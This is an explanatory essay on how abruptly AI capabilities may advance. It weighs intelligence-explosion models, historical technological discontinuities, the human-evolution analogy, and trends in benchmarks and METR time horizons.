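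Estimates of efficiency growth differ by more than a factor of ten. The cost of reaching a fixed score on a graduate-level science test has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for cheaper hardware. But efficiency has grown by only about 9% a year if one counts only the improvements that help equally at every scale, as measured by Gundlach and colleagues. The first figure implies a return of about 1.4 and the second a return of about 0.1. The low figure may be more relevant to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, since training runs would then stop growing. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were scaling up, and might find other kinds if they stopped.

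Tadepalli's model leaves out the need for experimental compute, which might prevent an explosion even when both conditions hold. It also treats AI that chooses research directions better than the best people as only a more efficient human researcher, which could make an explosion look less likely than it is.

### Faster algorithms without broader abilities

Better algorithms don't necessarily bring AI closer to transforming the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which increase economic output. The feedback loop between AI and AI research requires only the narrow ones. AI might become extremely good at programming, mathematics and making models cheaper to run, where computers can check results quickly, but remain mediocre at work where good feedback is scarce.

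Chan and colleagues make a similar point about data. An AI system can practise programming by making many attempts and learning from those that pass a test, but in biology it may have to wait for the results of a laboratory experiment. If abilities that depend on such experiments improve slowly, there could be an intelligence explosion in AI research while much of the gap to transformative AI remained.

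The acceleration could also be brief. Suppose two parts of a model's software each account for half of the computation it needs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part came to need no computation, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, in which progress accelerates until the part AI can improve is nearly perfect. A more capable AI might then start improving the other part. Narrow AI might also discover a much better learning method and so gain broader abilities.

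### Feedback through chips and the economy

Feedback loops through chips and investment could add to the one through software. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, describes how abundant AI could boost both technology outside AI and the production of goods and services. Their 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, works out when several feedback loops that are each too weak to cause an explosion alone can cause one together.

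Suppose that 1% more software efficiency speeds up software progress by 0.7% and the accumulation of chips by 0.4%. Suppose also that 1% more chips speeds up chip accumulation by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. With either loop alone, growth would slow down over time, because 0.7 is below 1. But an increase of 1% in both speeds up both by 1.1%, so growth accelerates. In general, growth accelerates if the matrix of these effects has a largest eigenvalue above 1. In this example, it is 1.1.

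An explosion is therefore possible even if r is below 1 for software. Chan and colleagues also report the working paper's result that some hard-to-automate tasks needn't prevent an explosion if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. But chip production expands slowly, so an explosion that depended on it would probably take years to cross the gap.

### How strong the feedback is now

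These models mostly describe a time when AI does most of the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale.

The calculation starts from recent growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1, and research effort has to double for each doubling of efficiency to keep up the pace. A doubling of efficiency raises a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15% to sustain that pace.

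Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say it is also very likely an overestimate.

The threshold is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 9%. At tenfold, the highest estimate Cunningham and colleagues list, it falls to about 7%. But research effort may have grown faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.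 If more research effort produced the same progress, the return would be lower and the threshold higher.

### Naam's case against an explosion

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical, arguing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Naam points out that real research is harder than benchmarks and that ideas get harder to find. Companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up the current pace, so they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. As of September 2026, Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

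Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to Cunningham and colleagues' model, but their own figures of 9% and 15% imply that the loop needs to strengthen by a factor of less than two. Much of such a difference could come from how far one trusts engineers' reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. That is a gain of 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points, and the loop would then need to strengthen by a factor of about four to seven.

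The argument about resources is persuasive for the near future. If growth in staff and chips slows, AI has to make up for the lost growth before it can speed up research. The lack of acceleration so far is weaker evidence. In the growth equation, research labour starts to depend strongly on software efficiency only as AI takes over from people, so we would expect little acceleration while people still do most of the work.

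The modellers agree with Naam that the loop probably isn't self-sustaining yet, but they expect it to get stronger. Cunningham and colleagues say that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so an average since early 2025 probably understates how much one more point helps now. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold. METR (2026), a note on the economics paper by two people who co-wrote it, lists several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out. It finds overwhelming evidence for none of them and concludes that an extended and rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

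Someone who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion can still expect developers to cross the gap soon. Naam expects AI to improve much faster than almost any other technology. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, also rejects a fast takeoff but expects at least a year of rapid progress at the frontier. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that AI safety discussions should centre on an intelligence explosion.

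### Measured and guessed parameters

Researchers have measured some of the numbers in these models fairly well, but they know least about how much research speeds up as AI becomes more capable.

| Parameter | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Effect of more training compute on capability | The best measured, at about 4.5 ECI points per doubling. Applying it to better algorithms assumes that they help equally at every scale. |
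| Growth in research staff | About two- to threefold a year at leading companies, but the counts include people who don't do research. |
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Indirect estimates, mostly from threefold to tenfold a year. Training compute is uncertain for models since 2024. |
| Returns to research effort, r | Inferred from growth rates. Central estimates run from 0.8 to 1.9. |
| Share of research spending that goes to experiments | Estimates for a few companies, with little information about changes over time. |
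| Share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers | No public data. |
| Substitution between labour and compute, σ | Two conflicting estimates from the same 27 observations. |
| Effect of more capable AI on research effort | Almost no direct evidence. Most of what exists is workers' own estimates of their productivity. |

AI companies could supply much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, though using AI labour instead of people would make it cheaper. A company could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

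## Comparisons with past technologies and human evolution

Until AI companies publish such measurements, forecasters can look at how suddenly past technologies and human abilities improved. Most technologies have improved in small steps, which suggests that the last AI before transformative AI will be nearly as capable. But human ancestors went from unremarkable apes to dominating the planet within a few million years of splitting from the ancestors of chimpanzees, which suggests that a small change to a mind can have enormous effects.

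### How AI Impacts measured jumps

The most extensive study of past technologies is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), updated until 2020. AI Impacts (2019) explains that the researchers collected about ninety suggested cases of abrupt technological change by offering a bounty, asking on Facebook and Quora, and searching Google Images for steep graphs. They studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, and preferred trends with good data.

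For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years of progress it represented at the earlier pace. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by two a year, and reaches 800 with a new invention. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old pace but took five, so the invention is a 95-year discontinuity. Because the researchers subtract the time that passed, a measure that stands still for a century and then makes up all the lost progress at once has no discontinuity.

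They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. A jump was robust if, in a researcher's judgment, the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point. That judgment depends partly on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The SS Great Eastern, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But British warships, which the researchers used as a stand-in for all ships, had followed a trend closer to a hyperbola, and the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

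The researchers found 88 jumps of ten years or more, 39 of them large. Fourteen were both large and robust. These came from ten events, which Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
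| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | about 350 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
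| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per unit of mass | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The study included two AI trends, chess ratings and errors in image recognition. Neither had a jump of even ten years.

### What the jumps had in common

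Several of the jumps came from machines that had been improving steadily for years before they could do the task. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record-breaking ocean liner in 1909. If it had had the range to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. Aeroplanes first crossed the Atlantic non-stop in 1919, averaging about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record for crossing the ocean therefore jumped even though the speed and range of aeroplanes had both improved gradually.

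A ballistic missile has to cross a similar threshold. It has no power for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the 1950s. Grace points out that someone following the speed of rockets could have seen this jump coming. These payoff thresholds, discussed earlier, show that predecessors can improve on trend for years without affecting the measure people care about, and that tracking other measures can help people anticipate a jump.

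Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends had 4.6 jumps each on average, while the other 22 had 0.7. The six trends that came closer to tracking a product's main purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, had two jumps in total, neither of them large.

This makes sense because a builder can usually push one feature very far by sacrificing others. The Great Eastern never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly, and the gun was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. If AI developers aim to make AI useful overall, we should expect fewer jumps in usefulness than in any particular ability. However, six trends is a small sample, and at least half of the jumps in product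 features came from just two areas, ships and tall structures.

A technology's importance was a poor guide to whether it caused a jump. Penicillin caused no ten-year jump in syphilis deaths in the United States, and the printing press caused no robust jump in the number of books. Book production did grow faster after the printing press, with its doubling time falling from 104 years to 43. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in growth, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. After the superconductor of 1987, for example, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would probably start a period of faster progress, leaving less time to adjust than the jump alone implies.

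### How much a low base rate shows

Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years in each trend, or about a 1% chance per decade. That average includes long periods when little changed, whereas AI is changing fast, so a better guide is the share of all progress that came in such jumps, which averaged 14%. If transformative AI corresponds to some level on a similar trend, there is about a 14% chance that a large jump carries the trend past that level.

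Even 14% is probably too high for a typical technology, because the researchers searched specifically for jumps. But it is higher than AI Impacts once assumed. Its earlier case against a jump near AGI, described in the section on conceptual arguments, started from an "extremely low base rate", when AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. After the larger study, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

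In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the discontinuities seemed big. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, about 8% of technologies have a large, robust jump at some point in their history. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had found large, robust jumps in three of the eight listed technologies it had studied, so a third is a reasonable guess. Sempere then raised the figure to about 30% for AI, partly because GPT-3 seemed like a possible jump, but admitted having no principled method for the adjustment. Commenters thought GPT-3 had followed existing trends.

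A more serious difficulty with measuring jumps in years of past progress is that they look small in a field that moves quickly. In the same discussion, one commenter offered reassurance that investment couldn't cause a large discontinuity by imagining a secret government project that had spent $1 trillion on AI when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Given how fast AI's training compute was then growing, this ten-thousandfold lead would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead of the trend.

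For example, if effective compute grows by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, a discovery that carried AI across Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude overnight would be a jump of about three years' progress, too small for AI Impacts to count. World output grows much more slowly, at about 3% a year, so an overnight rise of only 34% would be a ten-year jump, and a doubling would be a 23-year jump. The rarity of ten-year jumps is therefore some reason to doubt that output will jump without warning, but very little reason to doubt that AI capability will.

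Progress that looks smooth to the people following it can also look abrupt to everyone else. Another commenter asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the perspective of Tokugawa Japan or the Aztecs. Similarly, a company that keeps its best models to itself may see a series of small improvements where everyone else sees one large jump.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons were the largest of the ten jumps relative to past progress in their own field. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half the power of the same weight of TNT to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power.

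Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, gives two reasons why nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power. First, nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per unit of mass as chemical ones, with nothing in between. This doesn't fully explain the jump, because the first version of a powerful technology can make poor use of it. For example, jet engines can drive a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to break the speed record broke it only narrowly. Second, a nuclear chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so Grace argued that there could be no weak early version.

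A commenter objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. The American Davy Crockett had the power of only ten tons of TNT, and a crude plutonium bomb can blow itself apart before most of the material reacts. Someone replied that the Davy Crockett was also small, so its energy per unit of mass was much closer to that of other nuclear weapons. They also asked whether a weak bomb would have been easier to build than a strong one, which is the question that matters most for AI. If it wouldn't, nobody has a reason to build the weak one first. Christiano's argument for gradual takeoff assumes that slightly worse AI is easier to build, and the corresponding assumption may fail for nuclear weapons.

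The finding that nuclear weapons were no clear jump in cost-effectiveness rests on estimates in AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, in roughly 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost of the energy in a ton of TNT |
| --- | --- |
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1946, including development | $111,000 |
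| Planned American nuclear weapons, 2013 | $400 |

By these figures, early nuclear weapons were no cheaper than TNT for the same explosive energy, but the evidence is weak. The cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which a pilot about to drop one guessed, when an admiral asked, that it had cost $25 million. The prices of conventional explosives leave out the rest of the bomb. One aeroplane could deliver a nuclear weapon, while delivering the same power in ordinary bombs took a great many aeroplanes and crews. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) suggests that the cost of using the weapons may therefore have changed more abruptly than the cost of making them.

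One theory of why cost-effectiveness changes smoothly is that people buy each new technology as soon as it becomes worth the price, so no technology suddenly becomes a bargain. Grace rejects this explanation for nuclear weapons because even physicists generally thought they were impossible a few years earlier, so nobody had been waiting for the price to fall. Grace suggests instead that the weapons could have been much cheaper, but the United States was at war and paid heavily to get them sooner.

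If so, early nuclear weapons' ordinary cost-effectiveness was partly due to the war. A surprising discovery in AI could be unusually cost-effective from the start if nobody needed to spend so much on it. Nuclear weapons did eventually become much cheaper, with the planned weapons of 2013 costing about one-fortieth as much per ton of TNT equivalent as an extra bomb in 1946.

### Horses and engines

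Engines replaced horses much more slowly than nuclear weapons overtook TNT. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes how steam engines first took over long journeys. Twenty-nine coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830, and only one was left by 1833. But goods and passengers still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

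Cars and tractors eventually did almost everything horses could do. Early tractors were poor substitutes, and in 1940 most American farms still had horses or mules but no tractor, while only 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950 and 85% by 1960. Weak machines existed for decades before good ones replaced the horse, as a defender of gradual takeoff would expect.

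Someone who expects a sudden takeoff could answer that horse owners got little warning from the weak early machines. Crude early cars attracted little money because horses were better, but the cars improved quickly once they were worth buying. The number of working horses was an especially misleading sign of how soon machines would replace them, because engines that could do only part of the horse's work increased demand for the rest. An economist in 1900 could have looked back on decades of steam power and found no overall loss of work for horses. Similarly, low unemployment from predecessor systems would be only weak evidence that AI is far from replacing people.

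Machines also replaced horses while their advantage was still larger at some tasks than at others. Suppose a horse can plough one acre a day or haul five ton-miles, and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer with both should let the horse plough, which frees the tractor to haul another ten ton-miles. But if those ten ton-miles earn less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer is better off without it. Each farm reaches this threshold at a different time. Cheaper feed also delayed it, since the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930.

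The history of tractors is better evidence about the order of events than about their speed. Factories had to build each tractor, and farmers had to find the money to buy one. An AI company can run many copies of a new model on computers that already exist, so a similar sequence could take far less than fifty years.

### Chimpanzees and humans

The argument from evolution starts with the similarity between people and chimpanzees, whose lineages split only a few million years ago and whose brains share most of their design. Yet people have been to the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. If AI research follows a similar path, the last systems before transformative AI could resemble it in almost every technical respect and still be nearly useless.

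Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for what makes humans powerful. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, quotes his argument at length. A chimpanzee's success depends little on inventing things, doing science or passing on knowledge, so there may well be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at all three. Evolution couldn't select for those skills on the basis of their future value. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation, even though the benefits to a whole group can be enormous. Once conditions changed and selection began to favor the skills, they could improve very quickly. Developers, by contrast, want useful AI from the beginning and will adopt such improvements as they discover them.

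If Christiano is right, selection for human-like success would have produced something useful much earlier. AI Impacts concludes that it should be possible to make human-like but somewhat less capable agents with chimpanzee-sized brains. Such agents would be good predecessors.

In his 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still reveals something about how minds work, whatever it was selecting for. Brains that evolved for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people could also build nuclear power stations. He argued that natural selection adds genes slowly, so a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must have opened up a huge number of skills at once. On this view, evolution didn't pass through an animal with 95% of human generality and 10% of human impact because the underlying abilities don't fit together that way. Yudkowsky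 accused Christiano of noting that AI development is different and then assuming that the difference would make progress smooth.

Yudkowsky's argument shows that a small change can generalise widely, but not that the change must come late, after a long period of useless predecessors. Chimpanzees and people are also the ends of two separate branches, and every species between our common ancestor and us is extinct, so comparing the survivors makes the last step look larger than it was. Much of the growth in human power came long after the brain had reached roughly its present form, as Yudkowsky acknowledges, so it can't all have come from a change in brain design.

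Yudkowsky also conceded that AI might develop differently. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks by many small corrections, can absorb a wide range of shallow patterns far faster than evolution can add genes. In 2021 he considered GPT-3 less deeply general than a chimpanzee but better at many text tasks. He still thought someone might find the deeper kind of generality before the shallow kind had spread through the economy.

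### Cultural accumulation

Much of the difference between people and chimpanzees may lie in what groups can learn rather than in what individuals can work out. Ngo divides the relevant skills into general thinking, social skills, and cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. Chimpanzees are fairly good at the first two and seriously lack cultural skills. Ngo offers three explanations and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

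| Why other animals lack advanced culture | Probability | What it suggests about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culture isn't very useful until other skills are close to human level | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly even if developers aim for it |
| Culture would be useful, but evolution doesn't select for it directly | 45% | Developers who select for usefulness could avoid the jump |
| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve until other skills are close to human level | 15% | Once AI has the other skills, it could gain an important new one quickly |

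Simple mathematics supports the first explanation. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill survives for an average of 1/(1 − p) generations, counting the one that invented it. That is 10 generations at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A small improvement in copying can greatly increase how much knowledge a group accumulates. But skills differ in how hard they are to copy, so a group might start keeping them one at a time, which would make the overall change smoother.

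The explanation that supports Christiano is that evolution may have had trouble getting culture started, because language is no use to a lone speaker and listeners have to worry about lies. But Ngo points out that chimpanzees and other animals have evolved altruism, which faces similar obstacles. If a little culture would have been even more valuable to them, this explanation also leaves its absence unexplained.

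Ngo gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple, powerful improvement. Christiano's reply seems to depend on both claims being true. If they were independent, the chance of both would be 15%. But Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the arguments are speculative and cover a small part of the question.

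The 30% figure reflects the field's record. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. Still, Christiano's argument doesn't require developers to find every improvement. Even if they missed as much as evolution did, they would select AI systems for usefulness, which evolution never did with chimpanzees.

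Ngo's stronger point is that developers may be unable to select for usefulness directly. They train a network on whatever they can measure, such as predicting text, and hope that the resulting skills carry over to other work. They also understand little of what happens inside the network. A very important skill could therefore appear as a side effect of training, much as the human ability to do science appeared as a side effect of evolution. In Ngo's view, this makes AI unlike most technologies AI Impacts studied, whose designers worked out the details themselves.

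Some writers expect AI to go through something like humanity's cultural explosion. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes and rejects their argument. The argument is that evolution built human brains, which then learned new abilities far faster than evolution could add them, and that training might similarly build something inside an AI that learns much faster than the training process does.

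The comparison with human evolution is weakest where it depends on genes. What an animal learns doesn't enter its genes, so most of that knowledge is lost when it dies unless others can learn it. Humans got around this limit through culture. Language models never had this limit to the same degree, because they learn from text that people have accumulated over centuries, and a developer can copy everything a model has learned. AI may therefore have already gained much of the benefit of culture while still well below human level in other ways. A further jump is still possible if AI systems can eventually make discoveries and build on one another's work without people.

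### Brain size and differences among people

Another explanation of human success is that we have bigger brains. A human brain has about three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. In one of his estimates, Davidson used a rule by which a model three times as large needs nine times as much training compute. If that rule holds, the gap between a chimpanzee and a person is just under one order of magnitude of training compute. Developers adding 1.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year would cross it in about nine months.

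But African elephants have about three times as many neurons as people, so neuron count can't be the whole explanation. AI Impacts adds that if more hardware brings outsized gains, developers should already be using a great deal of it by the time AI reaches any given level, because they would have no reason to put off such a cheap improvement. The argument therefore implies a jump only if the chance to use more hardware appears suddenly, for instance if someone finds a new algorithm during a hardware overhang.

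Differences among people also seem to support a narrow gap. AI Impacts notes that people who differ in intelligence seem to differ greatly in some abilities, such as developing new theories in physics. A model slightly better than a typical physicist might then be far more valuable to science. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and a great physicist's success also depends on training, colleagues and earlier discoveries.

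The same differences can also support the case for a gradual takeoff, because they give AI a wide range of human ability to pass through. At 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, the 30- to 300-fold increase in computation that Greenblatt estimated for Go would take between one and two years. A gap of that size would leave only a little time for useful predecessors.

AI Impacts also observes that humans have general intelligence that works but is far from the best possible. Evolution reached our level and did not go straight on to something vastly more intelligent. The usual explanation is that biology limits a brain's size and energy use. A developer with a data centre has much more room to increase both.

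### Where the comparisons clash

The evidence from both ship sizes and human evolution suggests that a trait can change abruptly when nobody is selecting for it. Shipbuilders weren't competing simply to build the largest possible ship, and evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science. Both comparisons therefore predict that AI's usefulness will grow more smoothly if developers can aim at it directly, and with more jumps if it is a side effect of training for something else.

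In practice, developers train models on tasks they can score, then decide which models to sell and improve partly by whether customers find them useful. Christiano's claim is about the field as a whole, where selection for usefulness is strong. This selection is weaker for abilities that customers don't ask for or can't easily judge, such as long-range strategy, and a jump in one of those could matter more than a jump in office skills.

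The disagreement is over whether partial versions of general intelligence will exist and be useful. The history of technology suggests that they usually will, with exceptions such as nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky interprets evolution as showing that the crucial ability comes as a package, so a mind that lacks a small part of it gets very little of the benefit. If that applied to language models, they should have had almost no economic use until they were close to human level at everything. But they became useful while they still had large weaknesses, and people did what the models couldn't. Ngo notes that a wild animal gets no such help and has to be competent at everything it needs to survive.

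This counts against the strongest form of the chimpanzee argument, in which all the predecessors are nearly useless. But models that are already useful could still undergo a change that generalises as widely as the one in our ancestors. The capability gap could then be large, although the world would have had some experience with AI before anyone crossed it.

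## Whether measured AI capabilities have risen smoothly

Tests of AI systems are more direct evidence about the gap than ships or chimpanzees. Scores can depart from a past trend by jumping or by starting to rise faster. Suppose a score has been rising by 14 points a year. If a new model adds seven points overnight and the score then keeps rising at 14 a year, that is a discontinuity equal to half a year of progress. If the score instead starts rising by 28 points a year without a jump, progress has accelerated. Both leave people less time to adjust, but only a large discontinuity creates a wide capability gap between one system and the next.

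### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small language models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, got almost no simple sums right, but accuracy rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Wei and colleagues called such abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

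Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring created much of the apparent suddenness. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of the apparent sudden gains occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, one of which gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the same kind of model improved smoothly. They also made image-recognition networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

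*Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, helps explain this with a simple model in which a long task consists of n steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability p once the earlier ones have, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success on each step | Success on a 20-step task | Longest task with a 50% chance of success |
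| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | 12% | 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 36% | 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 82% | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 98% | 693 steps |

When p, the model's success rate on individual steps, rises by a tenth from 0.90 to 0.99, its success rate on the whole task rises from one in eight to four in five.

The 2023 critique helps forecasters, since anyone who tracks partial credit can see the improvement coming. But the jump in usefulness is still real, because someone who needs all 20 steps done gets little from the earlier model unless they can find and repair the failed step.

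### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) reduces the dependence on any one test by combining many. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. With α = 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below, so their capabilities are three units apart.

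Lewis argues that a straight line on the index is hard to interpret because the assumed curve determines how much capability each gain in score represents, and other curves fit the scores about as well. People also design benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time. If AI progress were accelerating while new benchmarks covered ever wider ranges of ability, the index might still rise steadily.

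Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the rate of progress on ECI and three other measures: METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a line with at most one bend. A third used separate lines for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and for all other models. The other five steepened continuously, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date.

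A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted new results. It fitted each curve to the results up to some date, measured the curve's errors on results from the following six months, then added another result and repeated this.

Three of the four measures had accelerated. On those three, the two separate lines predicted best overall, with reasoning models showing a one-off jump in 2024 and a slope two to three times as steep. But several of the continuously steepening curves also predicted well, so it was unclear from the data whether progress had sped up once or was still speeding up.

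WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't trained them for. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. This is some evidence that the acceleration was narrower than the name "capabilities index" suggests.

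### METR's time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. For each model, it fitted a logistic curve to the chance of success against the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

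METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, growing about 3.3-fold a year. Estimates that concentrate on recent models put the doubling time at three to four months, and doubling every four months means growing eightfold a year. The shorter doubling time is an acceleration, but the steep curve on a linear scale is not evidence of one, because exponential growth at a constant rate also curves upward. If tasks are modeled as a series of steps, cutting the error rate tenfold makes the horizon about ten times as long, so errors that fall by a constant percentage each year produce exponential growth in the horizon. Lewis points out that if hours on this scale were equal units of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would outweigh all earlier progress in AI.

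The step model is too simple because it assumes that every step carries the same risk. If that were true, the horizon for 80% success would be about a third of the horizon for 50%. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 14 hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. Evidently some tasks of a given length are much harder for AI than others. The 50% horizon therefore overstates how much work people can safely hand over, and a model with a 50% horizon of two working days may still need supervision on a task that takes a person an afternoon.

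Equal multiples of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them thirty. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than extending it from thirty minutes to five hours. The leading models of 2023 and 2024 mostly had horizons in the easy range, where a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Since horizons have kept growing at least as fast beyond that range, ability has probably accelerated more than the doubling times suggest.

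The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically wrong. The trend could still be distorted if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, because their times would make those tasks look too short. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check whether this happened.

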